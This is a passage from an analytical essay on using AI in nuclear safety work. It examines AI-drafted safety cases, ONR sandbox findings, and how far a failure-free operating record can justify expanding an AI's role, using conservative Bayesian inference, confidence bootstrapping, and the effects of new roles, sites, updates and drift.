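Supporters of AI drafting usually reply that a qualified engineer will review every output. This works quite well for a wrong number, which the engineer can check against its source, but less well for an omission. Suppose a plant has 200 hazards and the model's draft lists 198. A reviewer could check every entry, find them all correct and approve the draft. To find the missing two, someone has to search for hazards independently, which is much of the work the draft was meant to save.

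*They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a commentator's blog post, compares AI drafting with the way nuclear sites account for their nuclear material. If a site loses track of material, it pauses operations until it has restored its controls and reconciled its records. The commentator complains that AI-written documents have no such protocol, only "a human who reads the output". Losing track of a draft is less serious than losing track of nuclear material, but an operator should at least know which parts of its safety case a model wrote.

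The regulator's review may not be fully independent of AI either, because ONR is testing language models for regulatory work. If an operator used a model to write a safety case and the regulator used one to summarise it, the plant could get its licence without anyone having thought the argument through. ONR describes its trials as responsible use and has not proposed such an arrangement.

Expert review therefore answers the objection only if the operator's engineers work out the safety argument themselves. They could analyse the hazards first, then use a model to edit the text or look for gaps. That would preserve most of the understanding that Guerra and Khlaaf want to protect, but it would save less time than the companies hope.

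Another reply is that a drafting tool has no access to the plant's controls. This does prevent the tool from starting a fault on its own. But the mistakes at Fukushima did not depend on access to the controls, and a wrong assumption in a safety case could likewise lead people to build or operate a plant badly. Separation from the controls also does not protect the confidential data that the tool holds.

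### The safety cost of leaving AI out

Keeping AI out of safety work also has drawbacks. Human inspectors miss about one defect in ten, and some inspection and waste work exposes people to radiation. ONR's innovation lead, Paolo Picca, said in Innovation News Network's *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation* that AI could reduce the dose workers receive during weld testing and help make quality checks more comprehensive. Under the ALARP duty, British operators could not easily justify rejecting a safer method just because it uses AI.

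This is a good reply to anyone who wants to exclude AI from all safety work, but the benefit has to be demonstrated for each use. In one of ONR's sandbox projects, an AI would pick out intermediate-level waste from less radioactive waste. Workers now do this by eye and with radiation detectors, and ONR reports that they have made no errors in assigning waste to categories. The AI's current detection performance is about 80 per cent. A separate detector would check the items the AI identifies but might not catch those it overlooks.

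The developers want to sort waste faster without losing accuracy. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which is responsible for cleaning up Britain's older nuclear sites, estimates that the technology could save more than £400 million and remove people from harm. The operator would have to weigh that safety benefit against any increase in wrongly sorted waste.

This reply is weaker for licensing documents, because drafting them faster does not reduce anyone's radiation dose. A model could still improve safety by finding mistakes in safety cases that engineers have already written. Guerra and Khlaaf's argument about understanding would hardly apply to that use, though their concerns about confidential data would remain.

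### ONR's finding on two narrow uses

In April 2026 ONR reported that it had found no fundamental reason why the approaches in its second sandbox would be incompatible with existing regulation. The project covered weld inspection and waste characterisation, both using models that perform a single task and do not learn in service. The finding is evidence against the claim that British rules exclude AI from safety work, but it does not answer Guerra and Khlaaf's argument, because the project did not examine generative AI.

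Even for those two uses, the finding is modest, and ONR based it on limited information from workshops. One of the project's aims was to accelerate deployment, so a sceptic might wonder how hard the participants looked for reasons to stop.

ONR was bolder in its May announcement, saying the project had demonstrated that "a wider range of AI uses can be pursued safely" under the existing framework. The workshops had explored more ambitious options than the industry first proposed, but that does not show they are safe. If an operator applies to use one of these systems, a separate ONR team will have to assess the actual design.

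## How much confidence failure-free operation gives

Suppose a nuclear operator has used an AI for several years without a failure. The three views differ on how much this record should count. If the safety case sets the AI's probability of failure to 1, the record makes no difference. Under phased deployment, it is the main reason to give the AI a larger role. Critics of AI in safety work fear that such a record will mostly make people careless. Statisticians have studied the same question for conventional safety software and found that the answer depends heavily on what the assessor had good reason to believe before operation began.

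### A clean record on its own

Under the formula for counting tests, 2,995 demands without a failure are enough to claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. But a system that fails once in 1,000 demands has only a 5 per cent chance of meeting another 2,995 without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts from complete ignorance, would give the system an even chance of doing so.

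Few operators would extend an AI's role on those odds. But assessors usually know more than this, because they have seen the design and the results of independent checks. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked out how to combine such knowledge with a record of failure-free operation. They start from the possibility that the system has no design faults that could cause a dangerous failure in its intended use. Such a system would never fail dangerously through its design. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the system has no such faults can therefore expect at least a 90 per cent chance of no such failure over any period, even before the system has met a single demand.

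Regulators and the public would also want to know what happens in the other 10 per cent of cases. Failure-free operation helps, because a faulty system might well have failed by now. How much it helps depends on how often the faulty system would fail, which nobody knows. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the assessor would have to give a probability for every possible failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that software experts can do this well. Weather forecasters and bookmakers are good at judging probabilities because they soon find out whether they were right, but an expert on safety software sees few systems and rarely learns their true failure rates.

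Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion. Researchers had already applied this approach to nuclear protection systems.

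### Finding the worst case

Let *P* be the assessor's initial probability that the system has no faults that matter in its operating domain. If it does have such faults, let *q* be its probability of failure on each demand. After *n* demands without a failure, the chance *R* of surviving another *m* is

*R* = [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*n*+*m*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*]

The numerator is the chance of surviving all *n* + *m* demands, and the denominator is the chance of surviving the first *n*.

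The assessor doesn't know *q*, so the method finds the value that makes *R* smallest. That value lies between the extremes, because a system with a very large *q* would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a very small *q* would probably survive the next stage too.

Take an assessor who is 90 per cent sure, and a next stage as long as the first, so that *m* = *n*. Writing *x* for (1 − *q*)^*n* gives

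*R* = (0.9 + 0.1*x*²) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*)

At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives *x*² + 18*x* − 9 = 0. The positive solution is *x* = √90 − 9, or about 0.487, and *R* is then 0.974. The chance of surviving another *n* demands is therefore at least 97.4 per cent.

If *n* is 1,000, the worst faulty system fails about once in 1,390 demands, so it had a 49 per cent chance of completing the first 1,000 without failure. The failure-free record therefore lowers the probability that the system is faulty from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. If it is faulty, it has about a 51 per cent chance of failing in the next 1,000 demands. Multiplying these last two probabilities gives the remaining risk of 2.6 per cent.

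For a stage one-tenth as long, the formula becomes

*R* = (0.9 + 0.1*x*^1.1) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*)

The minimum, found numerically, is at *x* ≈ 0.371, where *R* is 0.9963. The chance of surviving the next *n*/10 demands is therefore at least 99.6 per cent.

These calculations assume that all faulty systems share one value of *q*, which Strigini and Povyakalo proved is the worst case. If some faulty systems failed more often than others, the first *n* demands would tend to expose those, so a faulty system that survived would probably be one of the more reliable ones. With a single value of *q*, a faulty system that survives is as likely to fail on later demands as any other, so the predicted chance of future failure is higher.

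An assessor who guesses a seemingly pessimistic prior instead of doing this search may calculate a risk far below the worst case. For example, an assessor might assume that a faulty system is equally likely to have any failure probability between 0 and 1, which means that it would fail half the time on average. Even a short clean record would then rule out nearly all faulty systems. After 1,000 demands without failure, the calculated risk of failure in the next 1,000 would be about 0.006 per cent, more than 400 times lower than the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo also warn that the worst prior for one question may be far from the worst for another, so an assessor has to repeat the search for each new claim.

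The result depends on the same conditions as the test-count formula, including independent demands that resemble future ones and a reliable way to recognise failures.

### Small steps and large ones

The table gives the smallest possible chance of getting through the next stage without a failure, for two levels of initial confidence.

| Length of next stage | 90% sure of no faults | 50% sure of no faults |
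|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the record so far | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| As long as the record | 97.4% | 82.8% |
| Ten times the record | 92.7% | 59.6% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 50% |

After *n* demands without a failure, the faults to worry about are those that would cause a failure roughly once in *n* demands. They are unlikely to cause one in the next *n*/10 demands, but will almost certainly cause one in the next 10*n*. An assessor who is only 50 per cent sure can get the same assurance as one who is 90 per cent sure by taking a step one-tenth as long.

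Splitting operation into ten small steps does not make a failure less likely overall. The worst-case risks of ten steps of *n*/10 add up to about 2.7 per cent, slightly more than the 2.6 per cent for one step of *n*. Small steps are safer because the operator commits to less at a time, but only if it is prepared to stop. It can then stop after a near miss, and if a hidden fault appears early, the AI still has a limited role.

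Suppose the operator will accept at most a 1 per cent chance of a failure in any stage, and is 90 per cent sure at the start that there are no faults. Each stage can then contain about 29 per cent as many demands as all the tests and stages before it. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the first stage could have 290 demands, the second 374 and the third 483. After ten stages, the system would have met almost 12,800 demands, including the tests. The worst-case chance of at least one failure during those ten stages is about 7.6 per cent, so the operator also needs to limit the chance of failure over the whole programme.

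### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned this reasoning into a method for deciding how quickly to expand the use of a new system. In "confidence bootstrapping", some initial confidence justifies a little operation, and completing that operation safely justifies more. They developed the method mainly for self-driving cars.

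The main measure is the confidence horizon, the amount of further operation for which the chance of no mishap stays above a chosen level. In the simple model, the horizon is a fixed multiple *k* of past operation. If the decision-maker wants 95 per cent confidence and is initially 92 per cent sure that there are no faults, *k* is 5. If they are initially 90 per cent sure, their confidence over the same amount of further operation is 94 per cent, just short of the 95 per cent they want.

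If the fleet stays the same size, the multiple applies directly to calendar time. After two months without a mishap, Bishop and colleagues would have enough confidence for the other ten months of a one-year trial. If the vehicles were meant to last 30 years, five years without a mishap would give enough confidence for the other 25.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If vehicles enter service at a steady rate, total operation increases with the square of time. To reach *k* + 1 times the past amount, the operator needs only √(*k* + 1) times as long, so the horizon in calendar time is

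(√(*k* + 1) − 1) × time so far

With *k* = 5, one failure-free year supports about another year and a half of operation, rather than five years. A sudden expansion shortens the horizon further. In one example, a manufacturer has a horizon of 7.2 years after five years of steady production. Doubling the production rate at that point reduces the horizon to 5.8 years, and quadrupling it reduces the horizon to 4.5 years.

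In another example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, and its horizon falls to about ten months. If it instead adds three a month during the third year before moving to ten, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

The same arithmetic would apply to a nuclear operator that installs the same AI at several plants. If *k* is 5, two failure-free years at one plant would support ten more years there. Ten plants that used the AI equally often and under the same conditions would use up those ten plant-years in one year.

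*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that a similar process explains how software certification works in commercial aviation. Flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000 flights, while a successful type of aircraft may make tens of millions. The tests cannot support confidence in the type's whole lifetime, but they may support confidence in the first six months, when the fleet is small. Failure-free operation in those months then supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet.

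A single failure invalidates the argument, because it shows that the system has a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, since the owner of a product thought almost immune to design faults would normally take it out of service after a failure and find out why it failed.

This is a sensible response if the system should never fail, but not if a low failure rate is acceptable. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in its first 100, and about a 50 per cent chance by the 700th. After one early failure, Bishop and colleagues' method can't distinguish an acceptable system that failed by chance from a bad one. Zhao and colleagues have extended conservative Bayesian inference to records with a few failures, and ordinary statistics are enough when there are many.

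### What reactor trips could show

If an AI were part of a reactor's shutdown system, genuine demands on it would accumulate very slowly. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 95 US reactors under the regulator's oversight, including Palisades in Michigan, which had yet to restart. The NRC still listed Palisades at zero power in May 2026. If the other 94 each met one genuine demand a year, they would take about 32 years to reach a combined total of 2,995.

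The actual rate is lower. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) reports 46 initiating events, which involve unplanned reactor trips, in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 41 in 2022. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, which compiles NRC reports, gives an average of 41 trips a year over the last five full years, or about one per reactor every 2.3 years. It lists only 19 trips in 2026 by 10 November.

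Some of these trips would provide little evidence about an automatic shutdown system. Of the 779 trips in NukeWorker's records since 2011, operators started 315 by hand. Johnson and Ma classed 34 of the 41 events in 2022 as general transients, a group that includes manual and spurious trips. Plant quantities must therefore have actually passed a safety limit and required an automatic response well under 41 times a year.

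Even if every trip counted and every reactor used the same AI unchanged, the evidence would accumulate slowly. How much evidence the assessor needs depends heavily on their initial confidence.

| What the assessor wants to show | Demands without a failure | Years at 41 demands a year |
|---|---|---|
| No more than one failure in 1,000 demands, with 95% confidence from the record alone | 2,995 | 73 |
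| The same limit, with 95% probability, if 90% sure of no faults at the start | 747 | 18 |
| Chance of failure at the next demand below one in 1,000, if 90% sure of no faults at the start | 39 | 1 |

The rows describe different claims. Only the second gives a probability that the system meets the target. The third averages over the assessor's doubt about whether the system has a fault. If it does, it might fail about once in 40 demands and still have passed all 39.

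Nearly all of the reduction from 73 years to one therefore comes from the weaker claim and the 90 per cent starting figure, and very little from new evidence. An owner who gave a regulator only the number 39 would be hiding the most important part of the argument.

Simulated demands are quicker to collect than real ones, and the fewer real demands a system will face, the fewer tests it must pass to give the same confidence. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a protection system that will face 100 demands in its lifetime and has passed 1,000 realistic tests. With a 90 per cent prior, the chance of a lifetime without a failure is at least 99.6 per cent, as in the one-tenth case in the earlier table. The protection system of a reactor that trips once every 2.3 years would face about 26 demands in 60 years, so passing 260 realistic tests would give the same assurance.

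As with ordinary test counts, this argument works better for a simple shutdown system than for an AI that has to interpret complicated inputs. The initial 90 per cent is also harder to justify for the AI.

### Work the AI does every day

An inspection model gets far more use than a shutdown system, but most of that use tests only whether it raises false alarms. Suppose a factory makes 12,500 welds a year and one in 500 has a defect that needs action. The model will inspect 2,995 sound welds in about three months, which is plenty to measure its false alarm rate. But it will inspect only 25 welds with serious defects in a year, so reaching 2,995 would take about 120 years. Someone would also have to keep checking the welds it clears to count the defects it missed.

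A plant should record each error in detail from the first stage, including whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger, because these details may be impossible to reconstruct later. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied data that recorded a classifier's failures without distinguishing between the two. They found that such data could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tried to use them conservatively.

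The no-failure method does not suit the inspection model well, because the model's developers want it to find at least 90 per cent of defects and so already expect it to miss some. Nobody could be 90 per cent sure that it has no faults. Counting its mistakes and estimating the miss rate directly makes more sense. Bootstrapping might still apply to the whole inspection system if other checks are expected to stop every dangerous defect from reaching the plant.

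For an AI that adjusts a process continuously, hours of operation are a better measure than demands. The mathematics changes only slightly, but a thousand failure-free hours in the same conditions may provide very little new evidence.

### Why cars are different

Self-driving cars face much stricter targets than most nuclear AI, but they can collect evidence faster. American drivers have about one fatal accident in 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues report that, by the classical calculation, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95 per cent confidence that they are at least as safe. An assessor already 90 per cent sure that the cars were 100 times safer than American drivers would need only 69 million. That is a fourfold reduction, the same as from 2,995 demands to 747.

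A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, could cover 69 million miles in about seven weeks, while the US reactor fleet would take 18 years to accumulate its 747 demands. Many cars also run the same software, and their serious accidents are hard to overlook.

But developers update the cars often and the roads keep changing, so the chance of a mishap may also change. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) puts the distance needed for a meaningful evaluation at billions of miles. For cars sold to the public, Bishop and colleagues think their present method is suitable only for early use, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have accidents.

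They expect it to work better for small numbers of vehicles that do limited jobs in protected places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory. A nuclear robot in a sealed enclosure is more like the crane than a taxi. Its task is narrow, the operator can control its surroundings, and there is less pressure to keep updating it.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, used conservative Bayesian inference for robots and gave reactor monitoring as one possible application. They point out that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. The current design will therefore usually have no catastrophic failures on record, and ordinary estimates based on that record will be too optimistic.

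### Where the initial confidence could come from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that confidence that a system has no faults can come from the record of earlier products from the same organisation and process. They suggest it can also come from combining an estimate of how many faults there were before checking with the share of faults that the checking methods are known to catch.

Nuclear AI has little evidence from either source. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for development methods, an assessor with no other knowledge would need to see a method succeed on eight out of eight comparable systems to be 90 per cent sure that it would succeed on the next. Success here would mean producing a system with no dangerous faults, and nobody can be certain of that even after long service. The second source is no easier to use, because nobody knows what share of a trained model's faults current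 tests would find.

An assessor could accept a low failure probability instead of requiring zero. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance of surviving the next 1,000 is about 96.4 per cent, compared with 97.4 per cent if the assessor were 90 per cent sure that the system never fails. This approach works well for short periods, but over longer ones the assumed failure rate limits what the assessor can show. An assessor who starts from one failure in 1,000 demands can never use the calculation to show a lower rate, even after a billion demands without a failure. Bishop and colleagues therefore want developers to keep collecting other evidence while the system is in use.

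Even one failure in 100,000 is an implausible starting assumption for an image model. A prior probability is also a numerical claim, so the doubts that participants in the 2023 sandbox had about numerical reliability claims for AI apply to it too.

The equipment around the AI is a more promising source of initial confidence. Engineers may be able to specify and check a simple monitor, or a wall that withstands any force the robot can exert, well enough to be 90 per cent sure that no AI error will get past it. Bishop and colleagues make a similar argument for vehicles in controlled environments, but not for ordinary cars, because traffic is too complicated for simple monitors. This approach partly reconciles the first two views. The owner could assume that the AI makes mistakes, base the initial confidence on the monitor or wall, and use the failure-free record as evidence about the whole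 system.

It would still be easy to choose too high a figure. Bishop and colleagues mention that early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket. Both had gone through expensive development and checking. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX as examples of how badly wrong safety assessments can be.

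A small doubt can dominate the estimated risk. In an example from Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the chance of a mishap per mission is one in ten million, but allows a 10 per cent chance that it is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000. To lower it, the assessor has to reduce the 10 per cent doubt or show that the chance of a mishap in the bad case is below one in 100. Lowering the one-in-ten-million figure would change almost nothing.

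### Deploying on expected safety

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, offer an alternative for when high confidence is not possible before deployment. The developer would deploy a car when the evidence supports a reasonable expectation that it is safe enough, even if considerable uncertainty remains. The developer would then have to monitor the cars closely, investigate every incident and correct problems before they cause serious accidents.

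They still require the developer to first do as much testing and analysis as is reasonably practicable, follow rigorous engineering methods and have a strong safety culture. The developer must not set low standards at the start on the grounds that later updates will fix the faults.

Even a thorough programme misses some rare events. In one of Koopman and Wagner's examples, a developer builds its simulations from 100 million miles of road data. A particular event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in those data. There may be many such events, and a large fleet will meet some of them.

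Feedback that includes near misses can reveal problems sooner than counting only failures, because near misses are usually much more common than accidents. But somebody has to establish how near misses relate to real danger. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on human drivers taking over less often, since this does not by itself show that serious accidents are becoming rarer.

The case for deploying early is also stronger for cars than for reactor protection. Human drivers kill people every day, and those deaths continue while developers wait for certainty. Existing reactor shutdown systems work well, and a new one would get little feedback from 41 reactor trips a year across the whole US fleet. Koopman and Wagner's approach fits nuclear inspection better, because the AI might spare workers a radiation dose and people can check for its mistakes while other layers of protection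 remain. Strigini's example still applies, because expected safety has to account for the chance that the AI is much worse than its developers think.

The absence of accidents is poor feedback, as the Challenger example showed, because a clean record can hide a gradual relaxation of safeguards. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) therefore proposes measuring the safeguards themselves and comparing the results with the figures in the safety case.

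For a nuclear AI, the operator could count how often a monitor blocks a dangerous output. If the monitor misses one dangerous output in 1,000, and the AI goes from producing 10 a year to 50, the expected rate of misses rises from one in 100 years to one in 20. The operator would probably see the increase in blocked outputs within a year, long before the monitor first missed one.

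## Whether experience carries over when the role, the plant or the model changes

The calculations for failure-free operation assume that the next stage will resemble the last one, but phased deployment deliberately changes the AI's role. As deployment proceeds, the operator may also install the AI at another site or update the model, and the equipment around it may age. These changes break different assumptions, so the operator has to know what has changed before deciding how much of the earlier operating record still applies.

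### A new role

In the robotic glovebox, the operator might begin by having a technician drive the arms while the AI only prevents collisions. After three good years, the operator might want to let the AI carry out whole tasks alone. But a careful technician rarely brings an arm close to the wall, so the AI has had little practice there. An autonomous AI chooses its own path, and one odd movement could put the arm where no technician would have taken it. The operational profile changes because the AI now helps create the situations it must handle.

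The definition of failure changes too. A two-second delay may be harmless when the AI gives advice but could be dangerous when it controls the arm. If the old log recorded only wrong answers, nobody can use it to count the late ones.

In its second sandbox, ONR discussed using one AI solution for a similar function in several applications. It concluded that each new application would require reviewing the safety case again and revalidating the system, although general lessons from the first could speed up the next. It expected less to carry over if people relied on the AI more than before. This is a difficulty for phased deployment, because the purpose of each new stage is to rely on the AI more.

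### A new site

When an operator moves an unchanged model to another site, the model does the same task but receives different inputs. A model that uses camera images may work well in a bright modern hall but badly in an old waste store with dim lamps. Participants in the 2023 sandbox also worried about sensor noise, because a change in its level can make a model's output worse.

The advice from ONR and the Environment Agency to presume that existing training data are inadequate applies to such a transfer too. It puts the burden of proof on the operator, which seems right because the operator can compare the two sites much better than the regulator can. The advice is about training data, but the operating record is also a sample of the old conditions, so it makes sense to treat it the same way. The operator need not discard either, because testing the model at the new site may show that the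 old data covered the conditions there well enough.

A good overall record can hide a serious weakness in conditions that were rare at the first site. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a model that detects people and vehicles in road images. It found about 65 per cent of the 24,650 people in the test images. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only five out of 22, which gave an estimated detection rate of 25 per cent. Fewer than one person in 1,000 appeared in those conditions, so the misses barely affected the overall rate. At a site where a fifth of people appeared in those conditions, the same model would find about 57 per cent of people overall.

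Herd and colleagues keep a separate record for each combination of conditions, so that plenty of evidence from clear days does not hide a shortage of evidence from fog. A nuclear operator could do the same for normal power operation, start-up and refuelling. The records are only reliable if the results are labelled correctly. When the researchers deliberately moved some clear-day results into the fog group, the model appeared to perform better in fog.

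### Why normal operation may reveal nothing about accidents

The most important conditions at a nuclear plant may never have occurred there. Let *p*ₙ be the chance that an AI fails on an input from normal operation, and *p*ₐ the chance that it fails on an input from an accident. The probability of *n* normal inputs without a failure is

(1 − *p*ₙ)^*n*

and *p*ₐ does not appear in it. The same clean record is just as likely from an AI that would handle every accident correctly as from one that would handle none. Unless the assessor has some reason to think that the two failure rates are linked, the record should not change their opinion of *p*ₐ at all, even after 20 years.

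Years of normal operation show that the cameras, cables and computers are dependable, which would also help in an accident, but they do not show that the model could interpret a steam-filled image under emergency lighting or readings from a sensor that has gone off scale.

Even during normal operation, a long run of successes may mean only that conditions stayed easy. Salako and Muhammad calculated what happens when an assessor doubts that successive results are independent. More failure-free operation at first raises the assessor's worst-case confidence, but later lowers it, eventually towards zero. If easy conditions tend to persist, even a poor system can run for a very long time without failing.

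An operator can get better evidence by creating some of the difficult conditions, for example dimming the lights, blowing steam across the camera or feeding simulated accident readings to the model. The operator could learn more about *p*ₐ from a week of such realistic tests than from a decade of uneventful operation.

### An updated model

After an update, the model in use is no longer the one that produced the operating record. Developers might retrain a weld-inspection model because it missed a faint crack, and the new version might find such cracks but start to miss pores. A history of successful updates gives only limited reassurance because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a system can improve on average while individual updates make it worse. A forecast that extends the trend would not reflect a bad update until the next failure, but safety depends on the latest version.

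Frequent updates can also prevent any version from building up a useful record. If a system receives 500 demands a year and its developers update it every three months, each version will receive only 125. Even an assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure the system has no faults would need 747 demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000.

This supports the 2023 sandbox's advice to lock models and control every modification. ONR and the Environment Agency would put the training data under the same control, so that people know what each version was trained on. But even when the model is locked, other changes can affect its output. A replacement computer may round numbers more coarsely or respond at a slightly different speed, and the two regulators list both among the changes an operator has to consider.

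Continuous learning is the extreme case of a changing model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that continuous learning merges training and deployment into one process, so an evaluation soon describes a version of the model that is no longer in use.

The 2023 participants understandably doubted that anyone could justify such a system for safety work, and they expected problems with the site licence. If a model adjusts itself overnight, the change is arguably a plant modification that nobody approved, and the operating instructions were written for the previous day's model.

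A locked model, however, cannot learn from its mistakes. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes the British, American and Canadian regulators as saying that AI could be "dynamically retrained" to benefit from new experience and improve rapidly. An operator can get much of this benefit without letting the model change in service by saving the difficult cases, having the developers retrain a copy elsewhere, and installing that copy once it has passed its tests. This delays the improvement, but it means people know which model is running.

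### Drift

Drift is harder to manage than an update because it happens without anyone deciding to change anything. As a robot's motors age, the same command may move its arm less far than it did when the model was trained. Lamps grow dimmer, lenses collect dirt and sensors become noisier. These changes invalidate the assumption that the chance of failure stays constant over time.

If a model's performance is getting worse, its average over the whole record will be too favourable. For example, a model might miss 5 per cent of defects in its first year and one percentage point more in each later year as its camera deteriorates. After five years its average miss rate is 7 per cent, but its current rate is 9 per cent and next year's will be 10. Collecting more data would make the average more precise without making it a better forecast. The operator has to give recent results more weight, although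 there may be very few recent results for rare defects.

Checks on the equipment can reveal drift before the AI's mistakes do. For a weld model, inspectors could radiograph a metal sample with known defects every week and check whether the model still finds them. Running the model on stored images would not be enough, because those images never pass through the ageing equipment. The 2023 participants suggested watching for drift with a monitor that works on a different principle from the AI. They also thought combining several data streams could make a model less sensitive to a small change in any one of them.

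Participants noticed a possible gap in good practice for examining, maintaining and testing AI systems. The Nuclear Institute, the professional body for the British nuclear industry, says in its AI strategy that organisations need to define procedures for dealing with model drift and deteriorating datasets, and for deciding when to retire a model.

### Revalidation in proportion to the change

ONR advised in 2026 that revalidation should match the effect of the change. Starting again from zero after every change would make operators reluctant to replace a worn camera or correct a known mistake. Under ONR's approach, the operator would examine whether the change affects the system's inputs, the quality of its data, the model's behaviour or any safety function that depends on its output. ONR wants this to cover deliberate changes, such as upgrades and maintenance, and unintended ones, such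 as a gradual shift in the data.

For the weld model, replacing a lamp on the viewing equipment with an identical one might require only a brightness check and a few reference samples. A new type of X-ray detector would probably require new test images from that detector. After retraining the model, the developers would have to repeat the full test.

This is sensible, but it depends on someone being able to tell which changes are small, and ONR has not set thresholds. Even a change that looks trivial can alter a trained model's behaviour, so the operator may need to do a fair amount of testing before it can decide how much more is needed.

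Suppliers could make this harder, because an operator cannot assess an update if the supplier will not say what has changed. ONR expects disputes over intellectual property when operators ask for evidence about models or training data, and it advises operators to settle these matters early. The contract should provide for secure and traceable updates.

### The condition that lets old evidence count

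Statisticians have looked for ways to give the old record partial weight. Their usual condition is that the new situation is "no worse" than the old one, meaning that the chance of failure is no higher. The assessor states how confident they are of this, and conservative Bayesian inference then gives the worst-case conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to a self-driving car that moves to a new city or receives a new software version. The old record is 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 per cent confidence that the old version is at least as safe as a human driver. The table shows how many more failure-free miles they found were needed to make the same claim about the new version. The last column applies their formula to a system that has handled 747 demands without failure, assuming 90 per cent initial confidence that the old version has no faults and a claim of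 one failure in 1,000.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles for the car | Further demands for the other system |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | 203 |
| 80% | About 170 million | 1,904 |

Even if the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs more than a quarter of the original testing. At 80 per cent confidence it needs far more testing than the old version did, because the assessor had strong direct grounds for trusting the old version but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If the assessor had equally strong direct grounds for trusting the new version, 747 new demands would be enough without the old record. By the same formula, the old record reduces the testing below 747 demands only if the assessor is more than about 95 per cent sure that the new version is no worse.

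An extremely long record for the old version can even be a disadvantage. The longer the record, the more likely it is that the old version was exceptionally good, and the more easily its successor could fall short. In the worst case, the assessor's small doubt about the new version grows with it. Zhao and colleagues found that as the old record gets longer, the amount of new testing needed first falls and eventually rises again.

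*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies a change of conditions with the software held fixed. In its example, a self-driving car has operated in a city in autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The assessor is 80 per cent sure, for each period, that the car fails in no more than one driving scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90 per cent sure that summer is no worse than winter, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000.

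The paper puts this confidence at 0.844 after 200 summer scenarios without a failure and no winter experience. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off. The paper estimates that those 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 summer ones would.

The ceiling exists because the assessor is still unsure whether summer is worse. The following table splits the assessor's beliefs into four possibilities, chosen to be unfavourable while still meeting every condition in the example. The last column multiplies each possibility's starting probability by its chance of completing all 1,200 scenarios without a failure.

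| Possibility | Starting probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | Remaining weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in both | 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 62.1 |
| Unsafe only in winter | 10% | Always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Unsafe in both | 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Unsafe only in summer | 10% | Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 |

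Winter experience can make it unlikely that the car is unsafe in both periods, but a car that is unsafe only in summer would pass any number of winter scenarios. Only summer driving can reduce the weight on that possibility, and 200 scenarios reduce it just from 10 to 8.2. To raise the ceiling, the assessor needs more summer experience or stronger reasons to believe summer is no worse.

The weights in the table give a confidence of 62.1 / 73.3, or about 0.85, below the published 0.899. The same beliefs without any winter record give 0.83, compared with the published 0.844. The winter record may therefore add nearer two percentage points than five. The general pattern does not depend on the exact figures, but an operator should not assume that 1,000 old scenarios are worth 120 new ones.

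### When the record contains a failure

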